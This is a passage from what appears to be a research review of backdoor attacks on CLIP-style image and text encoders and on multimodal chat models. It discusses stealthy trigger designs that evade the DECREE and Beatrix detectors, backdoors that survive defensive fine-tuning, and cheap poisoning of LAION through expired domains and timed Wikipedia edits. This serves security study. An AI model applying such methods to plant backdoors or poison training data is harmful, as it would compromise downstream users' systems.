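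Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and every image's original embedding has a similarity of 0.2 to the target, with or without the trigger. The untouched encoder scores 0.2 on the first term and 1 on the second, for a loss of −1.2. An encoder that maps every image to the target has the same loss, because it scores 1 on the first term and 0.2 on the second. Only an encoder that maps images with the trigger to the target and otherwise reproduces the original embeddings can get close to the minimum of −2.

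### The attack on OpenAI's CLIP

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced this approach. The attacker may be the company that trained the encoder, or a stranger who downloads, alters and republishes it. The attacker has a clean encoder, unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, which can come from a web search. This picture is called the reference input, and its embedding is the target embedding. Since training could also shift this embedding, BadEncoder adds a third loss term that keeps it at its original position.

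To measure what each loss term contributes, the paper removes one at a time, using a ResNet-18 encoder trained on the 50,000 tiny training images of CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, a ten-class set of everyday objects and animals. The full attack had an ASR of 99.7%. Without the term that pulls triggered images to the target, the ASR was 9.5%, about the same as with the unaltered encoder. Without the term for the reference input, it was 59.2%. The term for ordinary images helps hide the backdoor, but the attack also fails without it. Removing it cut clean accuracy from 76.2% to 50.1% and the ASR to 9.1%, because the damaged encoder led the classifier to mislabel the reference input.

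The attack's weak point was the choice of reference input. With three different truck pictures, the ASR was 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, depending on whether the finished classifier recognised the picture as a truck. Using all three together gave an ASR of 99.2%, so an attacker who isn't sure which picture will work can supply several.

The choice of unlabelled images matters less, so an attacker doesn't need the encoder's training data. When Jia, Liu and Gong replaced CIFAR-10 with 10,000 photos of food, the attack success rate fell by about 1 percentage point on STL-10, 5 on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 13 on SVHN (house numbers).

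The experiments on CLIP used the CIFAR-10 training images and tested both trained classifiers and zero-shot classification. In the tests with trained classifiers, the trigger was a white corner square covering about 5% of the picture, roughly ten times the area of Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard.

| Test | Clean accuracy, original CLIP | Clean accuracy, altered CLIP | Trigger's success on original CLIP | ASR on altered CLIP |
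|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, trained classifier | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| STL-10, trained classifier | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| House numbers, trained classifier | 70.6% | 70.3% | 20.8% | 99.99% |
| Traffic signs, zero-shot | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| STL-10, zero-shot | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| House numbers, zero-shot | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100% |

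The fourth column, the attack success rate on the original encoder, is the control. Jia, Liu and Gong count all triggered test images, including those that show the target class. About a tenth of the STL-10 images are trucks, so a success rate of 10% in this column means only that CLIP still recognises trucks with a white square on them.

The zero-shot result for house numbers is weak evidence. The original CLIP is barely better than chance at telling the ten digits apart, and it already labels more than half of the triggered images "zero", the target label. The other five rows are much more convincing, since the trigger did little or nothing before the tampering and almost always worked afterwards.

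Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points with trained classifiers but by 1.8 points in the zero-shot test on STL-10. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on the altered embeddings can adjust to small shifts, while the text embeddings used for zero-shot classification do not change.

### Making triggered embeddings look ordinary

BadEncoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, which leaves two traces. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured both on a small encoder. The triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.27 for ordinary images. Their embeddings also lay far outside the region that ordinary embeddings occupy. The distance between the two groups was more than 14 times the distance between two random groups of ordinary images.

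Existing detectors rely on both traces. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives unrelated images similar embeddings, and Beatrix flags individual inputs whose embeddings look abnormal. DRUPE, an attack by Tao and colleagues, tries to remove both traces.

To move the triggered embeddings in among the ordinary ones, DRUPE adds a loss term for the distance between the two groups. It measures this distance by projecting both groups onto many random lines and comparing how they are distributed along each line (the sliced Wasserstein distance). Minimising the distance alone worked poorly because training also squeezed the ordinary embeddings together, so the triggered ones still stood out relative to their neighbours. DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the ordinary embeddings, which removes the benefit of squeezing them.

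To reduce the other cue, DRUPE replaces the single target with many. It makes cropped and recoloured variants of a few reference pictures, pulls each triggered image toward the nearest variant, and pushes the triggered images away from one another. Across nine combinations of small encoders and classification tasks, the average similarity between triggered images was 0.39 with DRUPE, compared with 0.96 with BadEncoder, and DRUPE's ASR was still 97.7%.

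Tao and colleagues also attacked a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and tested it zero-shot on STL-10, with "truck" as the target:

| Attack on CLIP | Clean accuracy | ASR | Similarity among triggered images | Similarity among ordinary images | Distance between the groups, relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 92.1% | 99.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 12.57 |
| Triggered images matched to target text, after Carlini and Terzis | 93.9% | 43.7% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 4.46 |
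| DRUPE | 90.3% | 91.4% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Hiding the embeddings reduces both attack success and clean accuracy on CLIP, which it hardly did on the small encoders. DRUPE's ASR is 8 points lower than BadEncoder's, and its clean accuracy is nearly 2 points lower. The comparison has no row for the unaltered encoder, but Jia, Liu and Gong measured 94.6% clean accuracy for the original CLIP on the same test. If that was the same version of CLIP, DRUPE lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, enough for a careful user to notice when checking the altered copy against published scores.

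In the second row, the attacker fine-tuned a finished image encoder on CIFAR-10 pictures, with the text encoder fixed, whereas Carlini and Terzis planted pairs before training started. The second row therefore does not measure how well data poisoning works.

Neither DECREE nor Beatrix did better than about chance against DRUPE on small encoders. Such results apply only to detectors that existed when the attack appeared. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) later raised the detection rate for classifiers built on DRUPE encoders from 4% to 60% by refining a different detector.

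### Making the backdoor survive more training

Bansal and colleagues proposed repairing a suspect downloaded encoder by fine-tuning it on clean image-text pairs. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *BadCLIP* to survive this fine-tuning and to evade detectors such as DECREE.

They start from the observations that a backdoor is easier to detect the more the attacker has to change the weights, and that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor by contradicting it. An arbitrary trigger such as a white square makes the backdoor easier both to detect and to remove, because the encoder has to learn a link between squares and bananas that nothing else in its training supports.

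BadCLIP optimises the trigger before changing the weights. Using the unaltered CLIP, the attacker looks for a patch that moves image embeddings toward those of banana captions and real banana photos. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on data in which some images carry the patch and a banana caption. Because the patch already moves images toward "banana", the weights need to change less. When the user later fine-tunes on clean data, the real banana photos in that data reinforce the region of embedding space that the patch moves images toward.

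BadCLIP fine-tunes the encoder with CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss and has no explicit term to keep the embeddings of ordinary images from shifting. It relies on the clean pairs in the data for that. Because the loss is ordinary, an attacker could also publish the poisoned dataset and let somebody else do the training, as Liang and colleagues point out. BadCLIP could therefore be classed as either tampering or data poisoning, although its main experiments assume that the attacker controls the training.

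After defensive fine-tuning, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 45.3 points higher than that of the leading earlier attacks. At least 45% of triggered images must therefore still have been classified as the attacker's target.

Optimising the trigger makes the results harder to interpret, however. Liang and colleagues describe the ideal case as a patch that fools the original model with no change to the weights. The closer the search comes to this, the more the patch exploits a weakness that CLIP already had, which the tampering only strengthens. Jia, Liu and Gong's table includes a control, the trigger's success rate on the original encoder. This control matters little for a white square, but for an optimised patch it is needed to work out how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor. A patch that works on the original weights also threatens users of the original model.

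A different attack from the same conference is also called *BadCLIP*. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) insert the backdoor through prompt learning, which adapts CLIP with little compute by training its prompts. They report an ASR above 99% in most of their tests on 11 datasets.

*BadCLIP++* (2026) extends the attack by Liang and colleagues with a small trigger that resembles a QR code and a step that selects which images to poison. It poisons 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, the same share as Bansal and colleagues, and reports a near-perfect ASR with no loss of clean accuracy across five architectures and 19 defences. The method also limits how far important weights can move and tightens the cluster of triggered embeddings around the target, whereas DRUPE spreads that cluster out to escape detection. A compact cluster should withstand further training better, but it brings back one of the cues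 that DRUPE removed, so an attacker may have to give up some stealth to make the backdoor more persistent. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same encoder.

### Triggers that people can't see

All of these attacks can leave a visible mark on the picture. Hiding the mark is difficult with encoders trained on images alone, because they learn to give the same embedding to differently cropped and recoloured versions of a photo, and can ignore a faint trigger as another such change. When Wang and colleagues tried the slight warp on small encoders of this type, its ASR was only 4 to 16%, although the same kind of trigger had reached 83.8% in CLIP training poisoned by Huang, Erfani and colleagues.

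Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, optimise the trigger to be imperceptible but distinct from these routine changes. They report that the attack works on five datasets and six training methods. DSBA uses a second network to generate a different faint trigger for each image, and the attacker trains this network and the encoder in alternation. The triggered images therefore share no single pattern that a detector could reconstruct. DSBA's ASR ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%, and clean accuracy stayed within 3 points of the unaltered encoder's.

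Because each image needs its own trigger, however, the attacker has to run the generator on every picture and submit the altered file, and can't print a sticker and put it on a road sign. The main results also come from a ResNet-18 and small images, with no test on CLIP, so they are weaker evidence about large vision-language encoders than the results for BadEncoder, an older and cruder attack. BadVision, which *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent attacks, tampers with the image encoders of multimodal chat models.

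### What tampering gains and costs the attacker

The main uncertainty about data poisoning was how many pairs an attacker would have to plant among hundreds of millions. That question doesn't arise when the attacker tampers with a finished encoder. BadEncoder uses every image in the attacker's set once with the trigger and once without, and no large body of clean data from elsewhere weakens the effect.

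The attacker can easily test the altered encoder before releasing it. For zero-shot classification, they can run almost the same test as a user, because CLIP's text encoder and prompt templates are public. If a reference picture fails, they choose another.

These attacks also need little computation. For the attack on CLIP, Jia, Liu and Gong went through 50,000 images 200 times, or 10 million image views, which is a fortieth of a single pass through the 400 million pairs that OpenAI trained on. DSBA took about ten hours on one graphics processor for a small encoder, twice as long as BadEncoder. A data poisoner, though, does no training, because the victim trains the model. Planted web pages could also reach every developer who collects them, while Jia, Liu and Gong state that BadEncoder works only on users who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

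Some papers describe poisoning during pretraining but run their experiments on an encoder altered afterwards. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, motivate their work with attackers who poison a tiny fraction of the pretraining pairs. In their experiments, they fine-tune a finished CLIP ViT-B/16 on data in which 10% of the images carry a trigger. This is a reasonable way to produce a compromised encoder for testing a defence, but it doesn't test the pretraining attack they describe.

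### Third-party copies and the publisher's original

There is strong reason to distrust third-party copies of OpenAI's CLIP encoder. Several groups have put working backdoors into the encoder itself, not just into laboratory models, and the altered copies scored within a few points of the original on ordinary images.

If a copy is supposed to be identical to the original, comparing the two files shows whether it has been altered. But many copies are meant to differ, for example because someone has fine-tuned them for medical images or compressed them to run on a phone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy name community fine-tuned checkpoints as one of the realistic routes for an attack. These checkpoints have no reference file to compare against, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights. The experiments don't address how many people download altered encoders.

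These experiments establish much less about the publisher's original encoder. All of the attacks start from the original and assume it is clean, and the loss defines normal behaviour as whatever $f$ does. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, likewise assume that a defender can use public encoders such as CLIP as trusted references. The control measurements on the original CLIP show only that one white square is not a trigger for a few chosen classes.

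The experiments show that a network of CLIP's size can carry a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. They don't show that poisoned web data could create one, because the attacker in these experiments trains the encoder directly on the trigger, which someone who only poisons web data can't do. Checking that a file matches the publisher's copy doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, the first of the two cases that Jia, Liu and Gong consider, because both files would contain the backdoor.

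## Whether a backdoor survives downstream use

A backdoor in an encoder does harm only if it still works in the system built on the encoder. Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned encoders with zero-shot classification and with a linear probe trained on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet photos. In targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable if and only if the zero-shot classifier was. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable while a probe on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis leave the explanation for this difference to future work.

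### How a probe can ignore a trigger

Zero-shot classification compares an image with captions, while a probe uses no captions. The probe learns from ordinary photos which differences between embeddings separate the classes, but it learns nothing about directions in which the embeddings of those photos don't vary.

Embeddings of three numbers are enough to show why this matters:

| | Embedding |
|---|---|
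| caption "a dog" | (1, 0, 0) |
| caption "a basketball" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| ordinary dog photo | (1, 0, 0) |
| ordinary basketball photo | (0, 1, 0) |
| dog photo with the trigger | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

All five vectors have length 1, so their dot products are their cosine similarities. The ordinary basketball photo has a similarity of 0.6 to its own caption and 0 to the dog caption, so the zero-shot classifier labels it correctly. The triggered dog photo has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog caption and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the basketball caption, so the classifier labels it "basketball".

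A probe scores each class by multiplying the three numbers by learned weights and adding the results. Each training photo changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. The third number is 0 in every ordinary photo, so a third weight that starts at zero stays there. The probe's scores therefore depend only on the first two numbers. These are 0.6 and 0 for the triggered photo, which the probe classifies as "dog" because the trigger moved it towards basketball captions but not towards basketball photos.

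A backdoor can also fail in the zero-shot classifier but work in the probe. If the trigger moved the dog photo to (0.6, 0.8, 0), its similarity to the basketball caption would be only 0.48, and the zero-shot classifier would still predict "dog". The probe would compare 0.6 with 0.8 and predict "basketball".

This may be why tampering works so reliably on trained classifiers. BadEncoder moves triggered images to the embedding of a real picture of the target class, which a probe would normally assign to that class, whereas planted captions pull them towards text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues got a result similar to BadEncoder's with a nearly invisible trigger. A classifier trained on their altered CLIP encoder gave the attacker's label to 99.95% of triggered images, while its clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.0%.

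The example shows that a gap is possible, but it doesn't fully explain what Carlini and Terzis saw. Targeted poisoning also relies on planted captions, yet it showed no gap. Their backdoor worked on only half the triggered images at the 0.01% rate, so many zero-shot decisions may have been as close as 0.64 against 0.60, and almost any change of classifier could have reversed them. A direct test would compare the direction in which the trigger moves embeddings with the directions in which ordinary photos vary.

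### One altered encoder in several uses

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, examined the problem more broadly with an audit they call DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation). They reproduced five published attacks on a CLIP ViT-B/32 that started from OpenAI's weights, then froze each altered model and changed only how they used it. The uses included zero-shot classification, training a classifier on the model's image features, search, and reordering a short list of search results.

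The researchers combined altered and clean encoders to find out which part of the model carries each backdoor. The table shows how often the attacker's target was the top result for each combination. It also includes BadTextTower, a new attack they developed.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder altered | Only text encoder altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
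| BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues | 9.9% | 99.9% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| Planted pairs, after Carlini and Terzis | 9.9% | 100.0% | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BadTextTower | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

A tenth of CIFAR-10's images show the target class, so the 9.9% in the first three rows does not indicate a backdoor. In all three attacks, the backdoor is entirely in the image encoder. This matters most for the planted pairs, which could have changed the text encoder instead. In this reproduction, the altered text encoder had no effect by itself.

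A person who reuses only the image encoder therefore inherits these backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier on the frozen image features, all three attacks succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images. For the planted pairs, this seems to contradict the gap that Carlini and Terzis found, but the experiments differed in several ways. Carlini and Terzis trained encoders from scratch and tested them on 1,000 classes, with a backdoor that worked half the time. Xiang and colleagues altered a finished model and tested it on ten classes, with a backdoor that worked every time. Both results can be right, because a strong backdoor can still work after a new classifier is trained on the features, even if a weak one doesn't.

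When Xiang and colleagues tested the prompt-learning attack by Bai and colleagues, it succeeded every time with both the trigger and the attacker's learned prompt, but only about 10% of the time, the level of chance, when they removed either. Ordinary zero-shot classification with the same model was also at chance. Yet they report 100% success for this attack on frozen image features, which is hard to reconcile with 10% for the trigger alone unless that test kept the learned prompt.

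### What the search results can't show

Xiang and colleagues conclude that users can't judge their risk from an attack's success in its original test if they use the model for something else. In their most striking result, BadEncoder, Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP and the planted-pair attack all score almost 100% in classification but 0.01% in image-text retrieval.

Image search may still be vulnerable despite these low scores. Zero-shot classification labels patched pictures "airplane" because their embeddings lie close to the airplane caption, so if an attacker uploads them to a searchable collection, a search for airplanes should often return them. Xiang and colleagues don't explain why this wouldn't happen, and they define their retrieval test loosely, with a pool of candidates that depends on the implementation. In their further search tests on COCO, a standard set of captioned photos,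 the trigger was a nonsense word added to the query. A backdoor for image patches shouldn't respond to that word, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

Their evidence that poisoned captions don't put a backdoor in the text encoder is also weaker than it looks. Adding the trigger to a query didn't bring up the attacker's target, but their copy of ToxicTextCLIP barely worked in its own setting. The target reached the top five results for 7.5% of queries, and for 21.5% with the best of eight training variants. Yao and colleagues had reported 92.7% for their word trigger on the same collection of captions. The measures aren't identical, but the reproduction appears to be much weaker than the original, so it can't show which part of the model would carry a successful backdoor.

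A backdoor can't affect a downstream system that never encodes the kind of input carrying its trigger, such as text for a trigger word or outside images for a patch. Xiang and colleagues sensibly mark such combinations as not applicable instead of counting them as safe. Their audit covers one size of CLIP and mostly uses CIFAR-10, so its percentages may not carry over to larger encoders.

### A backdoor in the text encoder

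BadTextTower addresses the gap that Xiang and colleagues saw in existing attacks. The attacker changes only the text encoder, so that adding the word "xbtd" before a description of a car makes it function like a description of an airplane. The training loss has three parts. The first pulls the triggered car text towards the airplane text and makes airplane pictures match it. The second preserves ordinary text embeddings and classifications. The third prevents the trigger from making the text match pictures of anything else or changing the meaning of other descriptions.

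After training, airplane pictures matched the triggered car text better than any other description 99.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 98.0%. The combinations in the table suggest that the text encoder carries the attack, since the backdoor worked whenever the altered text encoder was present and never without it. The 99.1% figure alone doesn't show this, because training only the image encoder gave the same result. A classifier that used only the images was almost unaffected, at 0.17%.

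Xiang and colleagues tested the backdoor in search, using 200 queries about cars and a pool of 5,000 COCO items, 250 of which concerned airplanes. No query returned an airplane item in its top five results without the trigger, but every query did once the trigger was added. In another test, CLIP chose the best image from each of 500 groups produced by a clean image generator. The clean model picked the attacker's target in 24.8% of the groups, and the altered model picked it in all of them when the query contained the trigger. The attacker must get the trigger into the query, which is easy in their own searches but harder when the aim is to mislead other people.

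Image generators also reuse CLIP's text encoder, sometimes alongside others. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders, two of them from the CLIP family. An attacker had to compromise all three to replace the whole content of a picture. Changing one object often required compromising only one CLIP encoder, while changing the style or an action required compromising both CLIP encoders. A system with several encoders can therefore resist a backdoor in one of them, depending on what the attacker wants to change. The attack needs to change less than 0.2% of the parameters.

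### Chat models built on an altered image encoder

A multimodal chat model uses the image encoder's internal outputs for the parts of the picture, which can total more than 40,000 numbers, while a classifier uses a single embedding of about 512. To make the chat model describe a picture it wasn't shown, an attacker has to control most of these outputs.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack that makes a vision encoder's output for any triggered image resemble its output for a chosen target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The trigger is a pattern of faint noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same pattern works on every image.

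As in Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, the attacker first keeps the encoder unchanged and optimises the noise so that adding it to an image moves the image's features towards those of the target picture. The attacker then fixes the noise and fine-tunes the encoder on 5,000 ordinary photos. The loss has terms like BadEncoder's for triggered and ordinary images, plus one that helps the backdoor escape detection. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches for other noise patterns that would make the encoder give unrelated images similar features, and trains it to process images with those patterns as the original encoder would.

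Liu and Zhang tested backdoored encoders in two openly available chat models, using CLIP ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 and EVA ViT-G/14 in MiniGPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main subject of the target picture. On images from five datasets, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 98 to 99% of the time for MiniGPT-4. The backdoored encoder lowered LLaVA's scores on ordinary images by an average of only 1.4 points. The attacker had worked with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, but the backdoor also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version without further training.

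As a control for their optimised trigger, Liu and Zhang also optimised equally faint noise against the unaltered encoders. This noise succeeded on 10 to 53% of images with LLaVA, depending on the dataset, but on at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. Noise alone can therefore mislead the original LLaVA fairly often, and tampering with the encoder raises the success rate to 100%. In MiniGPT-4, almost all the effect comes from the altered weights.

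Liu and Zhang's test of BadEncoder is better evidence than the retrieval scores that success in one use doesn't predict success in another. BadEncoder had misled classifiers built on CLIP almost every time. When they adapted it to the encoder in LLaVA, its attack success rate was between 0 and 4%, and LLaVA became much worse at describing ordinary images. The same method reached 99 to 100% on the EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4. They suggest that LLaVA's smaller CLIP encoder couldn't learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour.

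These results concern tampering. For data poisoning, Liu and Zhang measured only how far a backdoor moves triggered images towards one target picture. Carlini and Terzis's attack raised the average similarity to that picture from 0.120 to 0.126 on one CLIP encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 on another. A data poisoner therefore has little control over the exact picture a chat model describes.

But the planted captions name a class, so this attack doesn't target a particular picture. An encoder poisoned with "banana" captions might still make a chat model mention bananas. Liu and Zhang's similarity test can't rule this out, because it doesn't involve a chat model. To test the risk from web data, researchers would need to build a chat model on an encoder poisoned during its original training, then ask the chat model about patched images.

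### Backdoors in BLIP-2

A backdoor in BLIP-2 could be in the image encoder, the Q-Former or the language model. Most published attacks on models of this kind do not change the image encoder. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, lists ten. Five train the module that connects the image encoder to the language model, three train that module and the language model, one trains the whole model, and one, BadVision, trains only the image encoder.

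In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) froze BLIP-2's image encoder and language model and trained only the module connecting them, on data with false answers. In a question-answering test, the attack aimed to make the model include a preset word, such as "banana", in its answer. They report attack success rates of 72.9% with a patch as the trigger and 98.4% with a second image blended over the whole picture.

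The paper's own attack uses an object already in the image, such as a dog, as the trigger, and poisons only training examples in which that object is prominent. Its ASR was 82.4% on the same test. In a captioning test on BLIP-2 with uniforms as the trigger, doubling the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 2% raised the ASR from 16.7% to 60%.

The attack left the image encoder unchanged, so these figures don't measure a backdoor in the encoder. They do show that an unaltered encoder passes on enough information about a patch for the next module to learn a rule about it. BLIP-2 can therefore contain a backdoor even if its image encoder is clean. Removing this backdoor would require replacing the Q-Former rather than the image encoder.

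*BackdoorVLM* allows a rough comparison with other chat models, although it doesn't include BLIP-2. Its main experiments fine-tune all the parameters of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. One of its five attack goals is the same as BadVision's, to make the model describe a target picture instead of the one it receives. The table uses the results for that goal:

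| Source | Model | Part the attacker trained | Goal | ASR, patch | ASR, blended image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | BLIP-2 | connecting module | preset word | 72.9% | 98.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | connecting module | preset word | 71.5% | 97.4% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5 | everything | target picture | 0.6% | 93.8% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Qwen2.5-VL | everything | target picture | 3.0% | 72.2% |

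The blended trigger works better than the patch in every row, probably because it changes the encoder's output for every part of the image, while a small patch directly changes only a few parts. The patch's failure in the benchmark is harder to explain. The different attack goal doesn't fully explain it, since the patch also had an ASR of 0% on LLaVA when the goal was to make the model refuse to answer. The training data and the parts of the model that were trained also differ, so we can't use these numbers to rank the models by how easy they are to attack.

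Triggers in the user's text worked much better in the benchmark. With the same small share of poisoned data, every text trigger reached at least 97% for the target-picture goal on both models. An audit of a chat model that covers only its image encoder would miss these attacks.

### Does a backdoor pass through the Q-Former?

None of these experiments tests an altered image encoder in BLIP-2 itself. The closest evidence is BadVision's success on MiniGPT-4. The original MiniGPT-4 appears to have taken both its image encoder and its Q-Former from BLIP-2. If Liu and Zhang used that version, their backdoor has already survived BLIP-2's Q-Former, though with a different language model behind it. In describing their main experiments, they name the encoder but not the connecting module, so this remains uncertain.

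BadVision would probably work on BLIP-2 as well, because the Q-Former receives only the encoder's output. If a triggered photo and a picture of a cat produced exactly the same output, the Q-Former would return the same 32 vectors for both, and the language model could not tell them apart. In practice, the match is only partial. On the EVA encoder, the average similarity to the target picture rose from about 0.50 to 0.76, but this was enough to mislead MiniGPT-4 almost every time.

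The prediction is much less certain for a backdoor from poisoned web data. Training on such data acts on CLIP's final embedding, while BLIP-2 takes its features from the layer before the last and compresses them. The compression could discard the trigger's effect, or preserve it while discarding details of the real picture. Researchers could test this without further training by placing an encoder with a known backdoor under BLIP-2's published Q-Former, provided the altered encoder has the same architecture as the original.

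## Evidence from web datasets and released models

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far in data or weights they controlled. A real attacker would first have to get poisoned pairs into a dataset that somebody else trains on, which Carlini and Terzis assumed was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider with little money could do this.

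### Buying a share of the training data

Publishers of public image-caption datasets usually release a list of web addresses, each with a caption, rather than the images themselves. The five billion images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy also discourage publishers from copying other people's photos. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites.

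The dataset's index stays the same, but the websites it lists can change. When a domain expires, anyone can register it and serve a different picture from the same address. People who download the dataset later get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different data. The attacker doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit, since the index lists them.

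To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, once from each of two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if it had expired and a registrar was selling it directly. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy names to resell them. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table gives their results for the seven image-caption datasets.

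| Dataset | Pairs | Data on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
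| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The last column multiplies the buyable share by the size of the dataset. The other three datasets contain celebrity faces and date from 2010 to 2015. They were more exposed, with 0.17% to 0.61% buyable, because older links have had more time to expire. (The paper's running text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets, which doesn't match its own table.)

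At July 2023 domain prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each. Huang and colleagues cite the work that reported the $60 figure but give the price as $10.

Even a new dataset is vulnerable to poisoning. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and on that day an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

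An attacker also needs people to keep downloading the data. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests to them, returning errors instead of images to avoid poisoning anyone. They counted a download only when a visitor requested at least 90% of the image URLs they controlled in that dataset. By this measure, LAION-400M was downloaded at least 10 times a month and CC3M at least 29 times a month. In all, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

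Split-view poisoning threatens encoders trained on public indexes, such as OpenCLIP's models and EVA-CLIP. It also threatens BLIP-2's Q-Former, which was trained mostly on LAION-400M. It would not have worked the same way on OpenAI's CLIP or on ALIGN, because neither OpenAI nor Google published an index, so an outsider could not have known which domains to buy. To poison the original CLIP, an attacker would have had to put poisoned image-text pairs online before OpenAI collected its data and hope that they matched OpenAI's search queries.

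An attacker who can't control a domain may still be able to poison a dataset with a well-timed Wikipedia edit. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month and copies them in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. The researchers estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia didn't limit or ban the account. This mostly threatens language models, although some image datasets also link to many Wikipedia pictures.

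### Would the purchased images be enough?

Carlini and Terzis assume the attacker can write the captions. An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have suitable ones. For example, to make CLIP misclassify one photo as an apple, the attacker buys domains hosting 1,000 images whose captions mention apples and replaces each image with that photo.

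Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each type of attack, they replaced only images from domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. They then trained an OpenCLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 epochs. One attack tried to make the model put ten photos into ten chosen ImageNet classes, and it succeeded for six. Another paired ten harmless photos with captions marked as unsafe in the dataset's index, so that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion would reject them, and it succeeded for nine.

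This run used 27 times as much data as Carlini and Terzis's run on 15 million pairs and appears to be the largest published experiment that poisons CLIP's original training. It shows that targeted poisoning can work in a dataset as large as OpenAI's. The 1,000 copies of each photo made up 0.00025% of the data, not far from the 0.0001% that worked 40% of the time in CC3M. Carlini and colleagues didn't test fewer copies, so we can't tell whether a handful would have been enough. Six successes in ten is also a rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

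The researchers didn't test a backdoor at this scale, and a shortage of suitable captions may be the limiting factor. The $60 pays for 41,000 images with captions on many subjects, while a backdoor needs captions that name one target. For their experiment, they looked for classes named in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, which suggests that many classes don't have tens of thousands of such captions.

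If a backdoor needs 0.01% of the pairs, an attacker who wants "banana" as the target in LAION-400M has to find about 41,000 captions that mention bananas. A budget of $1,000 buys roughly 204,000 images, so one caption in five would have to mention bananas, which is very unlikely. If a few hundred pairs are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the cheap domains probably contain plenty. An attacker can therefore control 0.01% of the images for $60, but may not be able to use all of them for one backdoor.

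### Looking for past attacks

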